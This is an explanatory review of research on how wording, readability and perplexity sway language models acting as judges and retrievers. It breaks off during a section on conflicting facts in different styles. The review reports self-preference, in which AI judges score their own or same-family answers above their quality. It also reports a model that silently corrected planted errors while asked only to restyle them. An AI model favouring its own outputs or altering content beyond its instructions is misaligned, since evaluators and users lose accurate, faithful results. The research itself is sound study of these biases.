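# How readability and predictability of wording affect the way language models weigh text

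## Readability, perplexity and the difference between wording and meaning

A language model is a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people also use them to search documents, summarise the results and mark written answers. Researchers studying these uses have found that a model's output can depend on a text's wording as well as its content. A model may favour one of two texts with the same meaning because that text is simpler, more formal or easier for the model to predict. A model that weighs evidence could therefore give a claim more or less weight for reasons unrelated to its truth.

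Consider one claim about a medicine in a plain and a formal wording:

- Plain: "The drug lowers blood pressure in most patients."
- Formal: "Administration of the pharmaceutical agent attenuates arterial hypertension in the majority of patients."

Readability is how easy a text is for people to read. Researchers usually estimate it with a formula, and a very common choice is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which J. Peter Kincaid's team developed for the US Navy in 1975. It gives the US school grade that a reader needs, so a higher number means a harder text. Martinc, Pollak and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Supervised and unsupervised neural approaches to text readability*, set it out as follows:

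grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The plain sentence has 8 words and 11 syllables, which gives 3.12 + 16.23 − 15.59, or about grade 4. The formal sentence has 13 words and 35 syllables, which gives 5.07 + 31.77 − 15.59, or about grade 21, nine years beyond the end of American high school. Nearly all of the difference comes from the longer words. The calculation doesn't take meaning into account, so scrambling the words in either sentence wouldn't change its grade.

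The two sentences may not mean the same thing. Hypertension is blood pressure that is too high, so the formal sentence is about people with that condition, while the plain sentence would also be true of a drug that lowered normal blood pressure as a side effect. "Attenuates" also suggests that the condition becomes milder, but a drug might lower blood pressure too little to do that. If a search system ranked the formal sentence higher for a query about treating hypertension, the cause might be its long words or its narrower claim. The ranking would be reasonable if the narrower claim were the cause.

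Experimenters therefore try to vary only surface features, such as sentence length or formality, which can change while the meaning stays the same. Their basic tool is the meaning-preserving rewrite, a new version of a text that people or a second model have checked against the original. In practice, wording and content tend to change together. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) includes the amount of information among its three measures of complexity, along with jargon and length, because harder language often carries more technical detail. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, ran into a worse problem when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions in four styles, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Unless the instructions included an example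 of a wrong answer left wrong, the model corrected the medical errors while it changed the style, so a comparison of the two versions would be between a false statement and a true one.

### How well readability formulas match readers

Formulas are still the standard way to measure readability. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched a database of peer-reviewed papers from 2025 and found 337 that used readability formulas and nine that used any kind of language model to assess readability.

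Still, readability formulas often agree poorly with readers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of scientific papers. On the correlation scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade reached 0.16. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which counts words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones, reached 0.37. Five language models did better when asked to rate the same summaries, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5, while most of the formulas put it at college level or higher. The long name of the disease made the summary score as harder to read, and the formulas don't measure how much it helps readers to be told that this is "a very serious lung disease". The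 sample was small, with 60 summaries of ten papers, so the exact figures are less reliable than the ordering.

In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) ranked more than twenty measures by their agreement with human labels on five English datasets, and found much the same ordering. Three set-ups that asked the language model Llama 3.3 for a rating had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2, while the best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6. They also classified the reasons people gave for their ratings of 90 explanations. The most common reason was vocabulary, which a formula can partly measure. But people also called a text elementary because it used an analogy, or advanced because its topic belonged to a university course, and counting syllables detects neither.

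Readability formulas do far better on texts that editors have simplified. On Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors rewrote for different school grades, Martinc and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.87 between the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the editors' grade. For average sentence length alone, the correlation was 0.91. These correlations are probably partly circular, since editors commonly simplify articles by splitting long sentences, and shorter sentences lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade.

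Readability scores can also be tested against how easily people read a text, as well as against their opinions of it. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults as they read newspaper paragraphs, some in the original and some in a version simplified by language teachers. They tested whether the change in a paragraph's readability score predicted the change in reading ease, measured by the time spent on each word, the share of words skipped and the number of backward glances. The older formulas, two commercial systems and leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 all predicted it weakly. The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is to a language model. So language models' ratings match people's opinions of a text better than formulas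 do, but they don't reliably predict how easily people read it. In experiments on wording, a Flesch-Kincaid grade is best used to show how far a rewrite has changed the length of words and sentences, because it is weak evidence of how easy people will find the result.

### Perplexity

Perplexity describes how surprised a given language model is by a whole text. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

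perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p₁, log₂ p₂, …, log₂ p_N)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −1 and −2. Their average is −1.5, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.8 equally likely tokens at every step. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, and the lowest possible value is 1.

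A text's perplexity depends on the model that calculates it and on how that model was trained. Changing the model can even reverse the relation between perplexity and difficulty, as Martinc and colleagues showed on the Newsela articles. Under BERT, a Google model trained on books and Wikipedia, perplexity fell as the school grade rose (a correlation of −0.67), so the articles for older pupils were more predictable. Under a small model that they trained on Simple English Wikipedia, perplexity rose with the grade (+0.57). BERT also differs from the small model in size and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training text. A second copy of the small model, trained on a similar amount of ordinary Wikipedia, allows a cleaner comparison, and its correlation was only +0.25.

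A model with a diet of adult prose may thus predict stiff, formal text more easily than simple text. Mishra and colleagues measured the perplexity of their four styles under Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, over 1,000 question-and-answer texts in each style:

| Style | One question in that style | Mean perplexity of the style |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure? | 8.6 |
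| Patient | My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it? | 13.1 |
| Colloquial | ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol | 51.6 |
| Clinical note | Most common etiology R-sided HF? | 62.0 |

Of the four styles, the one that uses "etiology" in a full sentence is the most predictable, and the chatty style has six times its perplexity. Official letters are a similar case. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) ran an administrative text through GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found low surprisal in stock phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits". Their evidence is a demonstration with a little manual checking, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Boilerplate recurs in the training data, which makes it predictable whether or not a lay reader can understand it.

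Simple text can also be more predictable. In the newspaper paragraphs of Gruteke Klein and colleagues, the simplified versions averaged 4.77 bits of surprisal per word against 5.01 for the originals, which corresponds to a perplexity per word of about 27 against 32. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) describes the relation between perplexity and difficulty as non-monotonic, since a simplified text with a restricted vocabulary can have higher perplexity than advanced academic prose. An experimenter who wants to know whether readability or predictability changed a model's output has to measure both.

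Low perplexity does not show that a text is well written. Among the examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made up of repetitions and a well-formed passage in very simple language had among the lowest scores. A well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. An unusual word raises perplexity more in a short sentence because there is little context around it.

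An experiment that compares a human original with a model's simplification may well change predictability and readability at once. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal narratives had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2. Rewriting lowered the average to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Four roles of a text

A language model can receive a text as a question, a passage to read, a document to rank or an answer to grade. Wording may affect the model's response in one of these roles but not in the others.

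When the text is a question, the user chooses the wording. A patient and a medical student may ask for the same fact, the patient in the patient style of the table above and the student in the textbook style. The concern is that one of them gets a worse answer.

A passage is text that the model receives along with a question, such as a web page or a patient's record. Experimenters can supply two passages that contradict each other and see which one the model's answer agrees with. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the answer agrees with it.

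A retriever is a model that ranks documents by their relevance to a query. Older search methods score a document by which of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. For the query "drug for high blood pressure", they would rank the plain sentence about the medicine first, because the formal sentence contains none of the query's rarer words. Many neural retrievers use vectors, long lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The system computes a vector for every document in advance and one for the query when it arrives, then ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. This allows "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" to match even though they share no words. Often a slower model, called a reranker, then processes the query together with each of the top documents and sets the final order.

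Retrievers gain this ability through relevance fine-tuning, which trains them on pairs of queries and passages labelled relevant or not. The pairs most often come from MS MARCO, a dataset of queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Training moves a query's vector towards the vector of its relevant passage and away from the others. If the relevant passages share a style, the vectors can come to encode it too. Researchers call it source bias when a retriever ranks model-written text above human-written text with the same meaning.

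An automatic judge is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Its operator writes a prompt containing the task, the scale and the text to grade. The best prompt Cachola and colleagues tried explained both ends of a 1 to 5 reading-ease scale and instructed the model to give a score with a reason and not to use readability formulas. In one set-up, Belem and colleagues added five graded examples to the prompt.

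The simplest way to get a score is to take the number the model writes. Grossman and Chen instead average the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, the score is 3.6, which reveals slight effects of wording that whole numbers would hide. This averaging, together with a fuller description of the scale where one existed, improved on earlier prompting on 13 of 14 datasets. When Thieffry and Martinc deleted the definitions of the reading levels from a prompt, the average rank correlation between the correct levels and the ratings of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, dropped from 0.598 to 0.465. A model used as a judge may also show self-preference, scoring its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

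### Easy reading in people, and three views of models

People prefer text that is easy to process, a well-documented effect that psychologists attribute to processing fluency. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at about chance. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*, found that readers rated rhyming aphorisms as more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. Daniel Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that readers thought a writer less intelligent when a short text used more complex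 vocabulary.

These results do not automatically apply to language models. A standard model does about the same amount of calculation for an unlikely token as for a likely one, so it has no extra effort to mistake for a flaw in the text. One view is that low perplexity itself still leads models to give a text more weight. Another is that models have learned from their training data to give more weight to certain kinds of prose, much as a reader might trust the tone of an encyclopaedia. A more sceptical view is that relevance and content matter far more than wording, and that style makes little difference when texts differ in either.

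## The view that models favour text they find predictable

A language model used to grade answers, or trained further as a retriever, still has the features it learned for predicting text. If its scores draw on those features, predictable (low-perplexity) text could score better than it deserves. People often prefer predictable text too, because garbled sentences are both bad and hard to predict. The view therefore needs evidence that models favour low-perplexity text more strongly than people do, regardless of who wrote it.

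### Automatic judges

Three papers from 2024 made the case for judges, using models that are now several generations old. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate the summaries in SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Experts had already rated the same summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers grouped the summaries by rating and averaged the perplexity of each group, using an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to calculate it. They did the same for the articles behind the summaries. These are the averages for coherence:

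| Coherence rating | Summary, rated by GPT-4 | Summary, rated by experts | Article, rated by GPT-4 | Article, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity 2.81 lower than those it rated 2, while the gap under the experts' ratings was only 0.44. The difference between GPT-4 and the experts was also wide for relevance (2.02 for GPT-4 against 0.88 for the experts), but it was small for fluency (1.44 against 1.32).

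Some of this may come from GPT-4's strictness. In another experiment by Stureborg and colleagues, GPT-4 often gave low scores for factual consistency where the experts mostly gave 4 or 5. A strict judge gives its top rating to fewer summaries, and that smaller group could have a lower average perplexity even if the judge doesn't favour predictable text. The results for the articles are harder to explain by strictness. An article's perplexity is not a quality of its summary, and the experts' coherence ratings hardly varied with it, yet GPT-4 gave its top ratings to summaries of the more predictable articles. Stureborg and colleagues call this pattern familiarity bias.

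Group averages don't show whether a judge overrates a particular text. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing the judge's score with a human score for each text, after rescaling both to the same mean and range:

- likelihood score = log of the probability that the model gives the text, given the input and the task
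- unfairness score = judge's score − human score
- BiasScore = rank correlation between the likelihood score and the unfairness score

A judge that overrates the most likely texts and underrates the least likely ones has a BiasScore near 1. If its errors are unrelated to likelihood, the BiasScore is 0.

The tests covered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on two kinds of text. For 2,846 English sentences that computer programs had written from database facts, the overall BiasScore was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. For 4,221 corrections of ungrammatical sentences, it was 0.43 and 0.21. Predictability is a reasonable clue to fluency but a poor one to whether a sentence reports the right facts, so a real bias should distort judgements of content more than judgements of fluency. GPT-3.5's results on the database sentences fit this, with a BiasScore of 0.43 for relevance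 and 0.40 for coverage of the data, compared with 0.26 for fluency.

The measurement has two weaknesses. OpenAI did not provide GPT-3.5's probabilities, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. The larger of the two biases is therefore a bias towards text to which a different model assigns high probability. The likelihood score also adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so a long sentence gets a low score even if every word is easy to predict. Part of the BiasScore may therefore reflect a preference for short outputs.

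The same researchers then tried to remove the bias by changing the eight graded examples in their prompts. They replaced the original examples, picked at random, with eight on which the judge had been most biased, shown with the human scores. On the database sentences, Llama 2's BiasScore fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. The correlation between judge and human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama 2 and from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5. The changes on the grammar corrections were in the same direction but small.

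### Self-preference as a preference for the predictable

A model's own output is usually predictable to it, so a preference for low-perplexity text might explain self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Eight models judged each pair of answers in both orders. The paper measures self-preference as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer.

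GPT-4 agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer (94%), but on only 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the other answer (42%). This difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight models.

That figure greatly overstates the bias, because people also chose GPT-4's answers in 88% of the 2,238 pairs, compared with 90% for GPT-4. A judge that ignored the text and picked GPT-4's answer at random in 88% of pairs would score about 0.75 on this measure. GPT-4 did much better than such a judge, and it chose its own answers about two percentage points more often than people did.

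Wataoka and colleagues tested the effect of perplexity on six open models, because the necessary probabilities were not available for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer at each level. In four of the six models (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and an OpenAssistant model), the judge's choices depended more on perplexity than people's did. For these four, the relation was much the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured lower perplexity more than people did in a further test. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text, which includes their own.

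This is the best of the 2024 evidence for the view because it separates authorship from predictability. Its weak point is the comparison with humans. Votes from website visitors are noisy, which weakens any relation between the votes and perplexity. A more consistent judge could therefore show a stronger relation to perplexity without making more mistakes.

A newer experiment, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem with the 0.520 figure by holding the author of an answer fixed and changing the judge. It used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge graded its own answers, because the answers from its family were written by a different model in the family. On average, an answer got 6.7 percentage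 points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Answers from the judge's own model family were also much more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2 against about 4 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a statistical model that already allowed for quality, style and length, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In a separate analysis, adding human verdicts on quality hardly changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382. Predictability thus accounts for much more of the family effect than measured quality does.

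Awuni and colleagues present the 61% as descriptive, not as a causal share. Some other feature of same-family text, such as a shared way of organising an answer, could both make it predictable and lead the judge to prefer it. Their likelihoods also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Those pairs counted as ties, so the 6.7 points come from fewer than half of the comparisons.

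### Source bias in retrievers

Many neural retrievers begin as language models such as BERT, so they could inherit a preference for predictable text.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite every document in two collections, using the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". Llama 2 rewrote 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact dataset and 109,739 Wikipedia documents from the NQ320K dataset, and ChatGPT also rewrote the abstracts. The models never received the search queries, so they could not tailor the documents to them. The researchers and their colleagues then compared 50 pairs of original and rewritten documents from each collection without knowing which was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all the abstract pairs and 98% of the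 Wikipedia pairs, and equally well written in 86% of the abstract pairs and 90% of the Wikipedia pairs.

The retrievers performed about equally well when a collection contained only the originals or only the rewrites. The bias appeared when both were present. ANCE, a neural retriever, put a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of the SciFact queries and a relevant model-written one first for 24.7%. Dai and colleagues express such differences as a percentage of the average:

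relative Δ = (human-written − model-written) ÷ (average of the two) × 100%

A negative relative Δ means that model-written text ranks higher. For ANCE, relative Δ is −9.4 ÷ 20.0, or −47%. Across four neural retrievers, relative Δ for the first result ranged from −25.5% to −47.0% on the abstracts and from −7.1% to −51.8% on Wikipedia. Over the top five results it was much smaller, at most −14.2% on the abstracts and −20.5% on Wikipedia. Twins tend to appear near each other in the results, so the bias mainly affects which one comes first.

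BM25, a standard word-matching method, favoured the human originals of the same texts by 23.9% and 16.5%. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because human-written queries share more vocabulary with human-written documents. Rerankers had some of the strongest biases, with monoT5 reaching −67.3% on the abstracts rewritten by Llama 2.

To explain the bias, Dai and colleagues measured every abstract's perplexity under BERT and found that the model-written versions were consistently more predictable. They also found that the vectors of model-written texts were more concentrated on a few main topics, which might make the texts easier to match with a query. Comparing the two sets of documents can't show which difference affects the ranking.

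Commercial search shows a similar pattern. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, collected about 10,000 websites from Google's conventional results and its AI-generated summaries, and found that the summaries tended to cite pages more predictable to the underlying models. Those pages may also differ from the others in many other ways, so the finding suggests that the question matters in practice but is weaker evidence that predictability causes pages to be cited.

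### Changing perplexity by changing the temperature

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) make the most developed argument that perplexity is the cause. Their first experiment varied perplexity while keeping the writer the same. A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Wang and colleagues had a small Llama 2 model rewrite documents at six temperatures from 0 to 1, then recorded each version's perplexity under BERT and its relevance score from a retriever.

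The documents came from three search datasets: DL19 (queries on miscellaneous subjects), TREC-COVID (biomedical) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers). Rewrites produced at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and received higher relevance scores. For the retriever ANCE, the correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on all three datasets, and two other retrievers, TAS-B and Contriever, showed the same relation. Annotators compared 20 rewrites with their originals for each dataset and temperature, and judged at least 95% of them equally relevant to the query.

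Correlations this strong can make the effect look larger than it is. They are calculated from the averages for each temperature, which removes nearly all the variation among individual documents, so a slight but steady trend across six averages is enough to bring a correlation close to −1. A higher temperature may also change the meaning slightly by making the model choose a less exact word, and a sample of 20 documents would probably not reveal this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes of meaning are unavoidable and use a statistical method to deal with them.

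### The causal graph and the regression

They first drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It contains these relations:

- A document's source, a person or a model, affects its perplexity.
- Its content affects its perplexity and also its true relevance to the query.
- True relevance affects the retriever's score, as it should.
- Perplexity also affects the retriever's score, and this is the bias.

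The bias is hard to measure because a document's content can affect both its perplexity and its relevance. For example, a document on a specialised subject might have high perplexity and also be a poor match for most queries. Its low score would then look like a penalty for perplexity, even though it was due to the subject.

Economists often handle such problems with an instrument, a variable that changes the suspected cause and has no other route to the outcome. Wang and colleagues use the document's source, because each text exists in a human and a model version with nearly the same content. The regression has two stages, with source set to 1 for a model-written document and 0 for a human-written one:

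1. perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder
2. relevance score = β₂ × (perplexity predicted in stage 1) + remainder

The second stage uses only the part of perplexity that comes from the source. This restriction is meant to exclude the influence of content. The result, β₂, is the change in relevance score for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of perplexity.

With an instrument that has just two values, this calculation comes down to a simple ratio:

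β₂ = (difference in average score between the sources) ÷ (difference in their average perplexity)

Suppose model-written versions score 0.2 higher and have a perplexity 0.4 lower, which is about the gap in these datasets. Then β₂ is 0.2 ÷ −0.4, or −0.5. The table gives the estimates for six retrievers, with an asterisk where the effect was statistically significant (p below 0.05):

| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
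|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | 2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 effects are negative, as the view predicts, and ten of those are significant. Neither positive effect is significant. Five of the significant results are on DL19, four on TREC-COVID and one on SCIDOCS. The retrievers score on different scales, so −28.15 for RoBERTa doesn't mean that it is dozens of times more sensitive than ANCE. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but point out that a search engine uses only the order of the scores, so even a slight advantage can repeatedly put the model-written version first.

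The regression gives a good estimate of the effect of perplexity only if source affects the score through perplexity alone, and it can't test that assumption. Rewriting a document can also tidy its sentences, remove digressions or state its topic more plainly. If a retriever gave higher scores for any of these changes, the average score of the model-written versions would rise, and the ratio would count the whole rise as an effect of perplexity.

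The results on TREC-COVID also fit the explanation poorly. RoBERTa and ANCE ranked model-written text well above human text on that dataset, with a relative Δ of −48.1% and −33.6% over the top three results. But their coefficients there are the only two positive ones in the table, so the estimated effect of perplexity does not account for the bias in these cases.

### The argument from training

Wang and colleagues also suggest why a retriever would learn to reward low perplexity. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, and the gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change would raise or lower it fastest. In BERT's original training, the model predicts hidden words, and the loss (L₁) is the average surprise at the correct words, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In relevance fine-tuning, the simplified loss (L₂) is the negative of the similarity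 between the query and document vectors, so a lower loss means a higher relevance score.

Their theorem relates the gradients of these losses with respect to d, the vectors for the document's tokens:

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two tables of numbers entry by entry. All entries of K are assumed to be positive, so the two gradients have the same sign everywhere. If a rewrite makes each token of a document more predictable, it lowers L₁ at each position and, by the theorem, also lowers L₂. The rewritten document then gets a higher relevance score, although its meaning is the same.

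The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The averaged vector of a relevant document points in the same direction as the query's vector.
- The matrix W that turns vectors back into words satisfies WWᵀ = I, which means that its rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- Relevance fine-tuning leaves intact the match between the part of the model that turns words into vectors and the part that turns vectors into words, so that each exactly reverses the other.

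With these in place, the word-prediction gradient for each token becomes a multiple of the document's vector. The retrieval gradient is a multiple of the query's vector, which points the same way as the document's, so the two gradients can differ only by a factor. These factors make up K.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumptions as approximations. For example, retrievers learn to line up queries with relevant documents, and fine-tuning usually changes a model in small steps. They also limit the theorem to retrievers that average their token vectors, and replace a standard non-linear step in word prediction with a linear one.

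Even with these allowances, the proof has gaps. If the model recovers every word exactly from its vector, as the third assumption requires, every document has the same, lowest possible perplexity, so there are no differences in perplexity to have an effect. The sign of K is also a problem. Its entries have the form λk ÷ (L(1 − k)), where λ is positive and L is the document's length, so they are positive only if k is less than 1. But the paper defines k as a sum of positive numbers whose squares add up to 1, and such a sum is never below 1 (0.6 and 0.8, for example, add up to 1.4). The argument gives a plausible reason to look for a link between the two kinds of training, but evidence for the link has to come from experiments.

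If learning to predict words and learning to rank text change a model in similar ways, retrievers that are better at predicting words should also be better at ranking. Wang and colleagues tested this by reattaching the word-prediction layer to six retrievers, and found the relation in all but Contriever. The relation would also explain an earlier observation that more accurate retrievers tend to have more source bias, since both accuracy and bias would grow with skill at prediction. But six retrievers is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides that skill.

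If this view is right, retrievers ranked predictable documents higher long before chatbots existed. The effect would have gone unnoticed because people wrote nearly all the documents, and would have become visible once models began to add text with much lower perplexity.

### Correcting scores for perplexity

An estimate of β₂ suggests a remedy, which Wang and colleagues call Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC). They take 128 queries with relevant documents, have a model rewrite the documents, and estimate β₂ for the retriever in question. They then adjust the score of each top-ranked document:

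corrected score = original score − β₂ × perplexity

Because β₂ is usually negative, this correction raises a document's score more when its perplexity is higher. For example, if a retriever's β₂ is −0.5, a human-written document with a score of 10.0 and a perplexity of 2.0 gets a corrected score of 11.0. Its model-written counterpart, with a score of 10.1 and a perplexity of 1.6, gets 10.9, so the human-written document now ranks higher. The retriever needs no retraining, and its operator can calculate the perplexities in advance.

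Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ on DL19 only and applied it to all three datasets. The table shows relative Δ over the top three results, in per cent, before and after the correction:

| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → 4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → 32.1 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
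| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → 9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → 1.1 |

On TREC-COVID the correction reduced the bias of every retriever, though four of them kept a sizeable preference for model-written text. On DL19 it worked well for five retrievers but overcorrected heavily for ANCE. On SCIDOCS only RoBERTa had much bias before the correction, and the correction gave four retrievers a strong preference for human-written text. A coefficient from one collection therefore does not suit every other. The correction mostly lowered ranking quality by less than two points on a 100-point scale, but BERT lost almost eight points on TREC-COVID.

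The method carried over somewhat better to text by other models. Using the same coefficients on SciFact abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, it changed RoBERTa's bias from −35.4% to 14.1% and ANCE's from −13.6% to 6.1%. GPT-4's rewrites left less bias to correct, with five of the six retrievers between −3.7% and −12.0% and coCondenser slightly favouring the human originals. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a search engine should make such corrections, since a rewritten document may be more coherent and more pleasant to read.

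CDC's success is weaker evidence about the cause of source bias than it may appear. Human-written documents in these collections have higher perplexity on average, so a bonus for high perplexity will raise their ranking whatever the reason they ranked lower. Later work on retrievers has also challenged the perplexity explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that even a perplexity measure fitted to the retriever failed to predict its preferences. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) investigates relevance fine-tuning as a possible origin of the bias.

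## The view that models learned from training data which prose to trust

An encyclopaedia article is usually more reliable than a chatty forum post, and a good answer to a search query is more often a tidy paragraph than a fragment of a page. A model trained on many such examples can learn to treat a text's form as a sign of its quality. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, because the model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but doesn't make the answer right. On this view, a preference for polished text comes from the data, and different data would have produced a different preference.

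Models could learn this shortcut in two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a paper on how models express obligation, notes that these collections lean heavily towards formal, edited prose. That alone would make formal prose predictable, but for the view to hold, formal prose must also be correct more often, or at least agree more often with other texts. The second stage is relevance fine-tuning, where the labels may favour well-written passages.

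In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this idea, that truthful authors share features in their writing and that a model learns to represent such authors as a type. They found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. This suggests that models learn something general about truthful text, but it isn't evidence that style is part of what they learn.

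### Conflicting facts in different styles

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested the effect of style directly. They invented 1,000 people, so that the model had no earlier knowledge of them. For each person, they made up two contradictory sets of facts, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, main subject and employer. To compare two styles, they presented one set in five biographies written in the first style and the other set in five written in the second. In the newspaper-style biographies, for example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while in the novel-style ones she was born in Paris in 1803.

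The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to two short, plain statements, such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is" followed by one date or the other. The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the fact from the first style got the higher probability, so 50 means no preference:

| Styles compared | Average over five facts | Birth date only |
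|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 80.1 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 75.5 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 |
| Social media over novel | 50.2 | 52.9 |

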